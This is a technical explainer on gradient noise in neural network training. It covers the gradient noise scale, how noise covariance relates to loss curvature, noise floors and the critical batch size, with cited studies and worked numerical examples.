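Gray and colleagues found that measuring the noise in the normalisation layers of transformers, the networks behind current language models, takes much less computation. These layers standardise each token's internal values and then apply a learned scale and shift to each value. In a model with 768 values per token, one example's gradient for the scales has 768 entries, compared with 589,824 for a square weight matrix of the same width. Their routine computes the lengths of these small gradients during the normal backward pass, and it ran at least as fast as the standard routine without the measurement.

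In a 111-million-parameter model trained on web text, the noise scale of the whole model was about 1.4 times that of the normalisation layers, and the two closely followed each other. The definition does not guarantee this, because the whole model's noise scale is an average of the layers' noise scales, weighted by each layer's share of |G|², and the normalisation layers' share is small. The relationship was observed in the networks tested and might not hold in another architecture.

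The evidence at a larger scale is weaker. Gray and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters twice on eight processors. Training reached 40% of the hardware's peak arithmetic speed when they recorded per-example lengths for every layer, and 57% when they recorded them only for the normalisation layers. A bug had shrunk the per-example lengths by a constant factor, and the researchers didn't have the budget for another run, so they rescaled the results to match the data-parallel estimate. The rescaled results can therefore confirm that the two curves have the same shape, but not that the ratio between them is still 1.4.

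| Method | Small batch | Extra cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | One processor's share | Computing a few lengths | Needs several processors, and fewer give a noisier estimate |
| Split batch on one processor | One piece | Computing a few lengths | Precision depends on the number of pieces |
| Per-example, all layers | One example | Substantial memory traffic | Slows training |
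| Per-example, normalisation layers | One example | None with a custom routine | Gives a proxy, about 1.4 times too low in the model tested |

Gray and colleagues used their measurements to design a batch-size schedule for the 111-million-parameter model. They increased the batch linearly to its usual size over training, roughly following the noise scale, and training reached the same loss in 18% less time than with a fixed batch. They compared the two with three random seeds but tested no other schedule, so any gradual increase might give some of the same gain.

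### Values in 433 training runs

Early measurements already showed a huge range. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues reported averages over training of 2 images for a small image autoencoder, 2,000 for a classifier on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and 24 million observations for agents learning the video game Dota 2. Systematic measurements on newer architectures came in November 2026, when Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenGNS*, released measurements from 433 runs:

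| Task | Model and data | Runs | Parameters | Batch sizes | Noise scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 180 | 11–179 million | 32–16,384 images | Tens of thousands of images |
| Language modelling | GPT-style transformer on web text | 178 | 22 million–1 billion | 32,768–2.1 million tokens | About 1 million tokens |
| Image generation | Diffusion transformer on ImageNet | 75 | 11–169 million | 64–1,024 images | Hundreds of images |

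For each task, the researchers trained models of several widths over a grid of batch sizes and learning rates. All runs used AdamW and maximal update parameterisation, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates so that settings tuned on a narrow model also suit a wide one. They estimated the noise scale by the data-parallel method, with four processors for the classifiers and eight for the other models. They ran most configurations with one random seed. A second seed for the classifiers gave almost identical noise scales.

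The noise scale rose as the loss fell. At the same training loss, models of different widths had roughly the same noise scale. Larger models ended with higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. McCandlish and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018 for LSTMs, an older kind of language model. If this pattern holds at larger sizes, a small model can be used to estimate the noise scale of a large one, at least over the losses the small model can reach. The largest model in OpenGNS had one billion parameters, far fewer than current leading systems.

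### The learning rate changes the answer

In OpenGNS, Aach and colleagues multiplied one language model's learning rate by 8 and by 16 and kept everything else the same. The noise scale varied by nearly a factor of ten, and was larger at smaller learning rates.

McCandlish and colleagues explain this with a bowl-shaped loss. Noise keeps the parameters partway up the walls, where the gradient is not zero. With a smaller learning rate they settle lower, so |G|² is smaller while Σ stays about the same, and the noise scale rises. In this model the noise scale is proportional to B/η. To test the prediction, they changed η, B or both partway through training to raise B/η 16-fold. The noise scale rose about 16-fold and returned to roughly its earlier value when they restored the settings. This happened in an image classifier trained with SGD and in an LSTM trained with Adam.

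Gray and colleagues repeated the test on their transformer and found that the noise scale changed with the learning rate as predicted, but not with the batch size. So the rule B/η is not reliable for converting a measurement from one batch size to another in a transformer.

When Aach and colleagues used the best learning rate for each batch size, the noise scales followed similar curves over a 16-fold range of batch sizes. A measurement from a poorly tuned run may therefore reflect the tuning more than the task. The learning rate also makes the rise in the noise scale during training harder to interpret. In the OpenGNS classification and language runs, the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak by the end, which would raise the noise scale even if nothing else changed.

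### Pitfalls

Averaging the ratio of the trace to |G|² over noisy estimates can bias the result. Suppose the trace is 3 and the true |G|² is 2, but the estimates of |G|² are 1 and 3 equally often. The ratios are then 3 and 1, which average 2 instead of the true 1.5. McCandlish and colleagues reduce this bias by averaging the estimates of the trace and of |G|² separately over many steps, then dividing.

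The usual way to average measurements during training is an exponential moving average, which multiplies the old average by α and adds 1 − α times the new measurement. This averages over roughly the last 1/(1 − α) measurements, which is 10 for α = 0.9 and 1,000 for α = 0.999. Aach and colleagues found that the average was too noisy at 0.9 and lagged too far behind changes at 0.999, and used 0.95 for language and 0.995 for images. Freezing the parameters and averaging over fresh batches removes the lag but requires extra gradient computations.

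The noise scale has the same unit as B, which can be tokens or sequences. If each example is a sequence of 2,048 tokens, a noise scale of 500 sequences is about a million tokens. McCandlish and colleagues chose tokens because the noise scale in their LSTM experiments depended mostly on the total number of tokens, not on how they were divided into sequences. But their standard sequences had only 20 tokens, so the conversion is less certain for long documents whose tokens have correlated gradients.

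When code averages the loss over a batch of B examples, each example's gradient is already divided by B, so its squared length must be multiplied by B². Without this correction, the squared length is 65,536 times too small at B = 256. Comparing per-example and data-parallel estimates on the same run reveals such errors, as it did for Gray and colleagues.

**Unequal shares of data.** The data-parallel method assumes that examples reach the processors at random. If one processor always receives code and another always receives news, their gradients differ even without sampling noise. The formula treats that difference as noise and multiplies it by roughly the local batch size. Dadsetan and colleagues warn of the opposite error in their own method, which measures only the spread within each processor and would leave out this difference.

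The formulas overestimate the noise scale when the training set is small, because they assume independent draws while real batches contain distinct examples. For the four gradients, using distinct examples lowers the expected squared length at B = 2 from 3.5 to 3, and the formulas return a trace of 4 and a squared signal of 1. The error is negligible when the noise scale is far below the training set size N, but with N = 50,000 and a true noise scale of 20,000, the estimate would be about 33,000. The CIFAR-10 classifiers reach this range late in training.

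## Finding how the noise lines up with the curvature of the loss

The gradient noise scale measures the noise by the trace of Σ, which ignores direction. To predict how the noise affects the loss, we also need to know how much of it lies in high-curvature directions.

### The cost of noise in one step

Wang and Wu (2023), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Noise Geometry in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, expand the loss to second order and average over the possible mini-batches. For small η, the expected loss after one step is approximately

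L − η|G|² + ½η²GᵀHG + ½η² tr(CH).

Full-gradient descent produces the first three terms, and noise adds the last. The trace tr(CH) is the sum of the noise variances along the eigenvectors of H, each multiplied by the corresponding eigenvalue.

At the start of the line-fitting problem, the trace of Σ is 10 and the eigenvalues of H are 22.7 and 0.26. tr(ΣH) would be 227 if all the noise lay along the steep direction and 2.6 if it all lay along the shallow one. The actual value is 147.

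Theorists usually assume a simple form for the unknown covariance. *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect* (2026) lists three in current use: noise of equal size in every direction, noise proportional to H, and, for squared error near interpolation, noise proportional to H times the loss. Under the first, the loss added by noise depends on the trace of H. Under the other two, it depends on the trace of H², which a few high-curvature directions can dominate. The choice also changes predictions about escape from sharp valleys and the stability of training.

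### The classical argument for noise proportional to curvature

The argument is for the cross-entropy loss, −log p, and uses a third matrix, the Fisher information matrix F. F is the average, over inputs and labels, of the gradient of −log p times its own transpose. Each label is sampled from the model's predicted probabilities for that input, not taken from the training set.

The first step relates F to curvature. Differentiating −log p twice gives

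∇²(−log p) = (∇p)(∇p)ᵀ/p² − (∇²p)/p.

The gradient of −log p is −∇p/p, so the first term is that gradient times its own transpose. When we average over labels drawn from the model, the first term becomes F. In the second term, the probability p of drawing each label cancels the p in the denominator, leaving the sum of ∇²p over all labels. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their second derivatives add up to zero. H therefore equals F if the real labels follow the model's predicted distribution.

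The second step relates F to the noise. Under the same condition, F is also the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ over the data. Σ is this average minus GGᵀ, and G is close to zero near a minimum, so Σ ≈ F = H there, and C ≈ H/B.

Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of one ambiguous photograph, 90 labeled "cat" and 10 labeled "dog". The model has one parameter, a score z, and predicts "cat" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the loss is p − 1 for a cat label and p for a dog label, and the second derivative is p(1 − p) for both. The loss is lowest at p = 0.9, where the average squared gradient is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The curvature there is also 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

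*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) makes this argument around the "true parameter", where the model's predictions match the data distribution. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) still uses the relation, basing its analysis on a theorem that the noise variance in any direction is proportional, up to constants, to the curvature in that direction.

### Where the argument breaks down

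A real training set usually contains each photograph once, with one fixed label. The label distribution for that photograph puts probability 1 on a single class, so the model matches it only if p = 1. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* that the usual classifier reaches p = 1 only with infinite weights.

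Suppose a two-class linear classifier assigns probability p = 0.99 to the correct label of every training photograph. For each photograph, the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the score is 0.01² = 0.0001, and the second derivative is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Converting from the score to the parameters multiplies both by xxᵀ, where x is the photograph's feature vector. The noise variance in any direction is therefore at most about 1% of the curvature. This bound, (1 − p)/p, falls as the fit improves.

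In this example Σ ≈ F fails, but H still equals F because the second derivative does not depend on the label. Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues note in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) that all generalised linear models have this property. In a deep network, the terms in ∇²p need not cancel, so H = F can fail too.

A low training loss does not ensure that H is close to the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ. Thomas and colleagues bound the distance between the two matrices using the chi-squared divergence between the data and the model's predictions. For an input with one fixed label, this divergence is (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that label. If 1,000 examples all have p = 0.99 and one of them changes to p = 0.001, the average loss rises from 0.010 to 0.017, but the average divergence rises from 0.01 to about 1. Because this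 is only an upper bound, the matrices could then be far apart, but they need not be.

They also give an example in which noise and curvature are unrelated, where the mean of a cloud of points x is estimated by minimising the average of ½|x − w|² over w. H is the identity matrix, so the loss is a round bowl, but Σ is the covariance of the points and can have any shape. Collecting more data does not bring Σ closer to H.

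Σ and H also have different units. Multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and Σ by 100. Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of natural-log units multiplies H by 1.44 and Σ by 2.08, so the two can be equal in at most one of these units. Zhang and colleagues conclude that any constant linking C to H must have the units of the loss. This rules out a universal constant, but Σ could still be proportional to H across directions at a single checkpoint.

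Equality fails in practice. Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, trained the image classifier ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with nine combinations of batch size and learning rate. Averaged over five runs per combination, the trace of H was 2.4 to 11.8 times the trace of Σ. The ratio was about 10 or higher at the largest learning rate and below 7 at the smallest. The network used batch normalisation, which is a reason for caution about the exact ratios.

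There is better evidence that the matrices have similar directions. Thomas and colleagues found them closely aligned in trained networks but different in scale. *Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) describes earlier measurements in which gradient variance followed curvature closely in a convolutional image network and reasonably well in a transformer.

### Squared error: noise proportional to the loss

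For squared error, a different derivation supplies a constant with the right units. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, start from the gradient on one example, gᵢ = rᵢ∇fᵢ, where rᵢ is the prediction minus the label and ∇fᵢ is the gradient of the prediction. The loss on that example is ℓᵢ = ½rᵢ², so

gᵢgᵢᵀ = 2ℓᵢ ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ.

They then assume that examples with large losses do not have systematically different prediction gradients. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, 2L times the average of ∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ. This last average is the Fisher matrix F for squared error, if we read each prediction as the centre of a Gaussian with variance 1. The Hessian is

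H = F + the average of rᵢ∇²fᵢ.

Mori and colleagues drop the second term on the grounds that it contributes little to the large eigenvalues. Neglecting GGᵀ as well, they get

C ≈ (2L/B)H.

At a minimum that interpolates the training data, every rᵢ is zero and L is zero, so the formula correctly gives no noise, even though H generally stays positive because the loss still rises around the minimum. With no noise, SGD that lands exactly on such a minimum stays there, however sharp it is.

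The line-fitting problem shows how far off the formula can be. At the minimum, 2L is 0.83:

| | Top left | Off-diagonal | Bottom right | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2L × H | 18.3 | 3.3 | 0.83 | 19.2 |
| Actual Σ | 8.0 | 2.3 | 0.83 | 8.8 |

The prediction is more than twice the actual trace because losses and prediction gradients are not independent here. The point at x = 8 has by far the largest prediction gradient, but it has the smallest error because it pulls the fitted line towards itself. The noise variance is 0.45 times the prediction along the steep direction and 1.08 times the prediction along the shallow direction.

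Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, show that Σ is exactly 2LF + GGᵀ at every parameter setting for a linear model with Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. They also measured the cosine similarity between Σ and F in linear, random-feature, fully connected and convolutional models, and found it close to 1 throughout training. But a cosine similarity close to 1 doesn't mean that Σ is nearly proportional to F. In the line-fitting problem it is 0.99, even though the noise variance is 36 times as large along the steep direction as along the shallow one and the curvature is 86 times as large.

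Wang and Wu argue that the formula cannot be justified as a description of the whole matrix, so they ask whether it predicts a single number, tr(ΣF), which determines how much the noise raises the loss when F is close to H. In the line-fitting problem, the actual value is 0.45 times the predicted one. They prove that this ratio stays within fixed limits for linear models and some two-layer networks, however many parameters the model has. The limits can be wide. If the slope of the network's activation function varies between 0.5 and 1, they are about a quarter and four.

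### How the relation changes with the type of minimum

Ziyin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD*, solve linear regression without assuming a form for the noise. The inputs are Gaussian, the data are unlimited, and each label is a linear function of the input plus a random error with variance σ². Let P be the covariance of the parameters as SGD moves around the minimum. The average noise covariance is then

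C = (σ²H + tr(HP)H + HPH)/B.

The first term comes from the errors in the labels and would remain even if the parameters sat exactly at the minimum. The other two come from the parameters' own movement. For one parameter with H = 1 and σ² = 1, solving for P gives these values:

| Batch size | Learning rate | B × C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.07 |

A fixed constant of σ² would predict 1 in every row. It works well when the learning rate is small or the batch is moderately large, but not when the batch is a single example and the learning rate is high.

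If the labels contain no errors, the first term is absent and the noise depends entirely on P. When training is stable, the movement dies out, and so does the noise. The noise from label errors also disappears if the model has enough parameters to fit those errors. Ziyin and colleagues calculate that, when the number of examples N and the number of parameters D are both large, the label-error term shrinks to σ²(1 − D/N)H/B. With 1,000 examples, 75% of the original term remains for a model with 250 parameters, and none remains for a model with 1,000 or more.

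A penalty on large weights also changes the noise, because it moves the minimum to a point where the data gradient is not zero. The penalty adds no randomness itself, since it is the same for every example. For small deviations from a general minimum, Ziyin and colleagues give the noise covariance as (2L/B)H − ggᵀ/B, where g is the data gradient and L and H exclude the penalty. They assume that every example's loss is close to the average.

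That assumption can matter a great deal. One example is a one-parameter regression with true slope 2, inputs of variance 1 and a penalty of ½w². The minimum is at w = 1, and each example's data gradient there is −x². The approximation gives 2L × H − 1 = 1 − 1 = 0, so it predicts no noise. This is correct if every x is 1 or −1, because all the gradients are then equal. But if x is Gaussian, the variance of x² is 2, so the true noise variance for a batch of one is 2. Their exact formula for Gaussian regression gives 2 because it adds the outer product instead of subtracting it.

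### The mean square of per-example curvature

Zhang and colleagues look for a relation that does not depend on the loss function. They consider one fully connected layer, which multiplies its input a by a weight matrix W, and compare two examples of the same class whose inputs differ by a small amount Δa. Changing the input by Δa changes the layer's output by WΔa. A small change in the weights can have the same effect, and the smallest one that does is

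ΔW = (WΔa)aᵀ/|a|².

For instance, if the model has a single weight of 2, raising the input from 1 to 1.1 changes the output from 2 to 2.2. Keeping the input at 1 and raising the weight to 2.2 has the same effect. The loss on the second example (input 1.1) therefore equals the loss on the first (input 1) with a slightly different weight.

The difference between the two examples' gradients is then approximately hΔw, where h is the Hessian of the first example's loss and Δw is ΔW written as a vector. Mini-batch noise consists of such differences. If Δw is equally likely to point in any direction, averaging over examples gives

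C ≈ (s²/2B) × the average of h²,

where s² is the variance of Δw in each direction. H is the average of h itself, so curvature is a mean and noise is a mean square. The units also match, because s² has the units of a squared weight.

Two directions with the same mean curvature can therefore have different noise. Consider these three directions in a set of 100 examples:

| Direction | Curvature of the examples | Mean (curvature) | Mean square (noise) |
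|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 for 10 examples, 0 for the rest | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 for 1 example, 0 for the rest | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.05 for all examples | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

Direction 1 has 10 times the curvature of direction 2 and 10 times the noise, so the noise is proportional to the curvature. If all 100 examples had a curvature of 0.5, the mean square would be 0.25, 100 times that of direction 3, and the noise in those two cases would be proportional to the square of the curvature.

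Most cases should fall in between. If every example's curvature is between 0 and a maximum κ, the mean square curvature is between the square of the mean and κ times the mean. Zhang and colleagues deduce from this that if the noise follows a power law in the curvature, C ∝ H^γ, the exponent γ is between 1 and 2. The proof requires the power law to hold down to arbitrarily small curvatures, so an exponent fitted over a limited range can fall slightly outside these bounds.

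They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, using plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.1. The networks were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which consist of fully connected layers, and convolutional networks (CNNs). In each network they analysed one fully connected layer with about 2,500 weights, and fitted the noise variance against the curvature along its steepest 200 to 1,500 directions. With all ten classes, the exponents averaged over four runs were:

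| Data and network | Squared error, measured | Squared error, predicted | Cross-entropy, measured | Cross-entropy, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.98 | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, MLP | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.51 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The measured exponents, including those from the runs with three and six classes, ranged from 0.96 to 1.12 for squared error and from 1.08 to 1.51 for cross-entropy. A direction with 10 times the curvature has about 32 times the noise variance if the exponent is 1.5, and about 12 times if it is 1.08.

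Zhang and colleagues traced the difference between cross-entropy and squared error to the examples with the highest curvature. Under both losses, one large eigenvalue dominates each example's Hessian. Under cross-entropy, the examples with the largest such eigenvalues also tend to have eigenvectors closer to the steep directions of the whole loss, which concentrates the noise in those directions. When they replaced these eigenvalues with their average, the exponent for the CIFAR-10 MLP fell from about 1.4 to about 1 under cross-entropy but changed little under squared error. They do not explain why cross-entropy creates this correlation.

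The exponent describes the size of the noise along each eigenvector of H, but the noise in different directions could still be correlated. They computed the correlation between the noise in every pair of the 100 steepest directions in a CNN trained on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. The average absolute correlation was about 0.066. It rose to about 0.2 when they rotated C at random, which preserves its eigenvalues but destroys any alignment with H. This suggests that C is aligned with H, though imperfectly. The average covers 4,950 pairs, so the few steepest directions barely affect it, even though the largest covariances between directions were there.

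The theory depends on several assumptions:

- Every example has a close match of the same class in the other batch.
- Each example's gradient is small compared with its curvature times the size of the weights.
- The equivalent weight changes have no preferred direction.
- The contributions of different examples are nearly independent.

The assumption about direction must fail under squared error at exact interpolation, because all gradients are zero there. That makes C zero, but the average of h² generally is not. The squared-error networks had not reached this point, since their training accuracies were only somewhat above 95%. The fitted exponents measure only how noise varies between directions, not its overall size.

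A single exponent may not describe a whole network. In an MLP with four hidden layers, the exponent fell from 1.39 in the first analysed layer to 1.11 in the fourth, and the combined layers did not follow one power law. The mean-square formula still predicted the noise in the combined layers well. Zhang and colleagues expect similar results in convolutional layers and transformers, but they tested only fully connected layers in small networks, because computing a Hessian for every example takes a lot of computation.

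### Testing alignment in your own network

The test below needs the leading eigenvectors of H and the gradients of individual examples, but no per-example Hessians.

1. Freeze the parameters at one checkpoint and choose one layer. Switch off random data augmentation and dropout, and fix the statistics of any batch normalisation, so that each example has a single well-defined gradient.

2. Find the K largest eigenvalues of the layer's Hessian and their eigenvectors, with K = 100 for example. The Lanczos method does this by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, without storing H.

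3. Project each example's gradient onto the K eigenvectors. For a fully connected layer with input x and arriving error signal δ, the projection onto an eigenvector in matrix form V is δᵀVx, so there is no need to form the gradient. The K × K covariance matrix of these projections is the part of Σ to examine.

4. Plot the logarithm of each variance on the diagonal against the logarithm of the corresponding eigenvalue. The slope estimates γ for this layer. Leave out eigenvalues that are negative or too small to estimate reliably. For squared error, also divide each variance by 2L times the eigenvalue, since a ratio near 1 in every direction supports the loss-proportional formula.

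5. Divide each off-diagonal entry by the square root of the product of the two matching variances, which turns it into a correlation. Average the absolute values.

6. Repeat steps 3 and 5 with K random directions at right angles to one another in place of the eigenvectors. This is equivalent to rotating Σ at random. Use several random sets to see how much the baseline varies.

The baseline is above zero because a few strong noise directions contribute to every random coordinate, which makes the coordinates correlated. If M directions of similar strength dominate, Zhang and colleagues calculate an average correlation of about 0.8/√M, or 0.18 for M = 20. They advise caution with a common alternative test, the size of CH − HC, which is zero when C and H share their eigenvectors. This test gives extra weight to pairs of directions with very different curvatures, and in their networks its result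 could be worse than the random baseline even though most correlations were small.

The number of examples also limits the precision. Even if the true correlations are zero, n examples produce an average absolute correlation of about 0.8/√n when the projections are roughly Gaussian. That is 0.08 for 100 examples, so a result like 0.066 couldn't be told apart from zero correlation. For 10,000 examples it is 0.008.

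## Predicting convergence and choosing a batch size

In a single step, noise adds about ½η² tr(CH) to the expected loss. Over many steps, each new error adds to what remains of the earlier ones, while the gradient keeps pulling the parameters back towards the minimum. The loss stops falling when these two effects balance.

### The noise floor

Take the loss ½hx², with one parameter x and curvature h. A mini-batch gradient is hx + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance σ²/B. One SGD step gives

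x ← (1 − ηh)x − ηe.

The error is independent of x, so the variances add. If x has variance V before the step, its variance afterwards is

(1 − ηh)²V + η²σ²/B.

V stops changing when this equals V itself, which happens at

V = ησ² / (Bh(2 − ηh)).

By then the mean of x has shrunk to zero, so the average excess loss is ½hV, or ησ²/(2B(2 − ηh)). This is the noise floor. With h = 1, η = 0.1 and σ² = 4, it is 0.105 for a batch of one and 0.0066 for a batch of 16.

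Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, also give the expected loss on the way there. After t steps, a fraction (1 − ηh)²ᵗ of the initial loss remains, and the noise contributes the rest of that fraction, 1 − (1 − ηh)²ᵗ, times the floor. Starting from x = 10, the example gives:

| Steps | Loss at B = 1 | Loss at B = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
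| 10 | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 30 | 0.195 | 0.096 |
| 60 | 0.105 | 0.0067 |

Over the first ten steps, the larger batch uses 16 times as many examples with almost no benefit. By step 60, it has lowered the loss about 16-fold. Doubling the learning rate η would speed up the early descent but raise the loss floor at B = 1 to 0.22.

With many parameters and a small η, the floor is approximately η tr(Σ)/(4B), provided H and Σ stay constant. It does not depend on the curvature because two effects cancel. In a single step, noise along a steep direction raises the loss more than noise along a shallow one, but the gradient also removes it sooner. Noise along a direction with curvature h accumulates for roughly 1/(ηh) steps, and a real run may end before the shallowest directions have had that many.

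### A bound for losses of any shape

The loss of a neural network is not a parabola, so theorists prove upper bounds instead of exact values. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) includes the standard bound, which assumes that the curvature never exceeds κ in magnitude, that the loss never falls below some value L_min, and that the expected squared error of the mini-batch gradient never exceeds a fixed limit. For independent draws, that limit is the largest value of tr(Σ)/B during training.

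The proof starts from the fact that a step raises the loss by at most −ηG·g + ½κη²|g|². The average of G·g is |G|², and the average of |g|² is at most |G|² + tr(Σ)/B. If η is at most 1/κ, the expected loss therefore falls by at least

½η|G|² − ½κη² tr(Σ)/B.

The total fall over T steps cannot exceed L₀ − L_min, where L₀ is the initial loss. Adding up the steps and dividing by ½ηT gives

average of E|G|² ≤ 2(L₀ − L_min)/(ηT) + κη tr(Σ)/B.

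The term with T comes from the initial error and shrinks as training continues, while the other term comes from noise and stays constant. Suppose L₀ − L_min = 10, κ = 20, tr(Σ) = 10 and η = 0.01. The initial-error term is then 2,000/T, and the noise term is 2 for a batch of one and 0.2 for a batch of ten. The noise term therefore becomes the larger of the two after 1,000 steps with a batch of one and after 10,000 steps with a batch of ten.

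For the parabola above, the noise term is 0.4 at B = 1 and the true long-run average of |G|² is 0.21, so the bound is fairly tight. It can be very loose when most of the noise lies in low-curvature directions, because it applies the maximum curvature κ to all the noise. The bound also guarantees only small gradients, which occur at saddle points as well as minima.

A run of known length can trade one term against the other. The best η is then proportional to 1/√T, a choice that *Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (2016) uses in a short proof of its own, crediting Ghadimi and Lan (2013) with the more general result. With the best η, the bound above becomes

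√(8κ(L₀ − L_min) tr(Σ)/(BT)).

B and T now appear only as their product, the total number of examples D. Doubling the batch and halving the number of steps leaves the guarantee unchanged. But the best η grows with B, and at some point it reaches the limit 1/κ. This happens when

B = √(D tr(Σ) / (2κ(L₀ − L_min))).

In the example, that is 158 for a million training examples and 316 for four million. So even this general bound implies a critical batch size, beyond which a larger batch no longer reduces the number of steps proportionally. This critical size grows as the square root of the number of training examples. The numbers come from a worst case and do not predict the critical size for any particular network.

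### Why interpolation removes the floor

Assuming a constant limit on the noise makes predictions too pessimistic when the model can fit every example. Suppose every example's loss is lowest at x = 0, but the curvature is 0.5 for half of the examples and 1.5 for the other half. The gradient on one example is 0.5x or 1.5x, so its standard deviation is 0.5|x|, which shrinks as x approaches 0. With η = 0.1, a step on one random example multiplies the average of x² by 0.8125, and a full-gradient step multiplies it by 0.81. Starting from a loss of 50, the expected loss after 60 steps is 0.00019 with single examples and 0.00016 with the full gradient, and both continue to fall.

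Garrigos and Gower prove this in general for losses whose curvature is at least μ in every direction. The expected squared distance from the minimum is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ × its initial value + 2η tr(Σ)/μ,

with Σ taken at the minimum. Interpolation makes that Σ zero, which leaves only the shrinking term. They prove a similar result for some non-convex losses, namely those in which |G|² is at least 2μ times the excess loss. There the floor is proportional to the gap between the lowest average loss and the average of each example's own lowest loss. In the line-fitting problem, the gap is the whole minimum loss of 0.42, because a line can fit any single point exactly.

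Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, show that convex problems have a critical batch size m* even under interpolation. Up to m*, one step on m examples achieves nearly as much as m steps on one example each. Beyond m*, a step is already nearly equivalent to a full-gradient step, so increasing the batch size further helps little. The critical batch size hardly depends on the size of the training set.

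Language models that see each text only once are far from this case. The same opening words can have many continuations, so no parameter setting predicts them all with certainty, and the gradient noise remains.

### The best step from a noisy gradient

McCandlish and colleagues derived a critical batch size from the progress that a single step can make. Their starting point is the second-order expansion of the expected loss from the previous section, which is a parabola in η. With C = Σ/B, its lowest point is at

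η_best = |G|² / (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B).

Let η_max be the best learning rate without noise, |G|²/(GᵀHG), and define the Hessian-weighted noise scale as

R = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG).

Then η_best = η_max/(1 + R/B). Substituting this back into the expected loss shows that the best possible decrease is

½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG) × 1/(1 + R/B).

A batch of size B achieves a fraction 1/(1 + R/B) of the noise-free progress. This fraction is one half when B = R. A learning rate more than twice η_best raises the expected loss.

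For the four gradients (2, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 1) and (3, 1), G is (1, 1) and the diagonal of Σ is 2.5 and 0.5. If H is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, then tr(HΣ) = 4 × 2.5 + 0.5 = 10.5 and GᵀHG = 5, so R = 2.1. The simple noise scale, tr(Σ)/|G|², is 1.5. With the entries of H swapped, the simple noise scale is still 1.5, but R falls to 0.9 because most of the noise now lies along the shallow direction. With R = 2.1, independent draws give:

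| Batch size | Best decrease in loss | Share of noise-free decrease | Decrease per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.129 | 32% | 0.129 |
| 2 | 0.195 | 49% | 0.098 |
| 4 | 0.262 | 66% | 0.066 |
| 8 | 0.317 | 79% | 0.040 |
| 16 | 0.354 | 88% | 0.022 |

### Steps against examples

If R stayed the same throughout training, and S_min were the number of steps needed without noise, a batch of B would need

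S = S_min(1 + R/B) steps.

Multiplying by B gives the number of examples, E = E_min(1 + B/R), where E_min = R × S_min is the number that the smallest batches would need. Eliminating B leaves a relation between time and computation:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1.

Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 million examples, so that R is 1,000:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 110,000 | 11 million |
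| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 110 million |

Raising the batch size from 100 to 1,000 cuts the number of steps by 82% and nearly doubles the computation. Raising it again to 10,000 cuts the remaining steps by less than half and multiplies the computation by 5.5. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, the minimum number of examples divided by the minimum number of steps. At this batch size, a run needs twice the minimum of each.

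R changes during a real run, so they fit this curve to completed runs and compare the result with the noise scale averaged over training. The derivation also assumes that each step lowers the loss as much as possible immediately, which can be a poor strategy in a long, narrow valley. They acknowledge both problems but argue that the curve may still describe relative speeds at different batch sizes.

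Their 2018 experiments covered image classifiers, image generators, an LSTM language model and video-game agents. For most tasks, they trained at many batch sizes, tuned a constant learning rate for each one, and recorded the steps and examples needed to reach several levels of performance. The curve fitted most of the results well. The critical batch size ranged from 20 images for an autoencoder to more than 10 million observations for the game Dota 2, and the simple noise scale usually predicted it to within a factor of ten. The Dota figure is weaker evidence because training at several batch sizes was impractical, so they used the batch size of the existing training run as a lower limit.

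The simple noise scale systematically overestimated the critical batch size for a digit classifier and underestimated it for the autoencoders. On a set of house-number photographs, where R was estimated by trying many step lengths along measured gradients, R predicted the critical size better than the simple noise scale did. The critical size typically grew at least tenfold during training, so a single value for a whole run omits much of the variation.

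### More data or a larger model?

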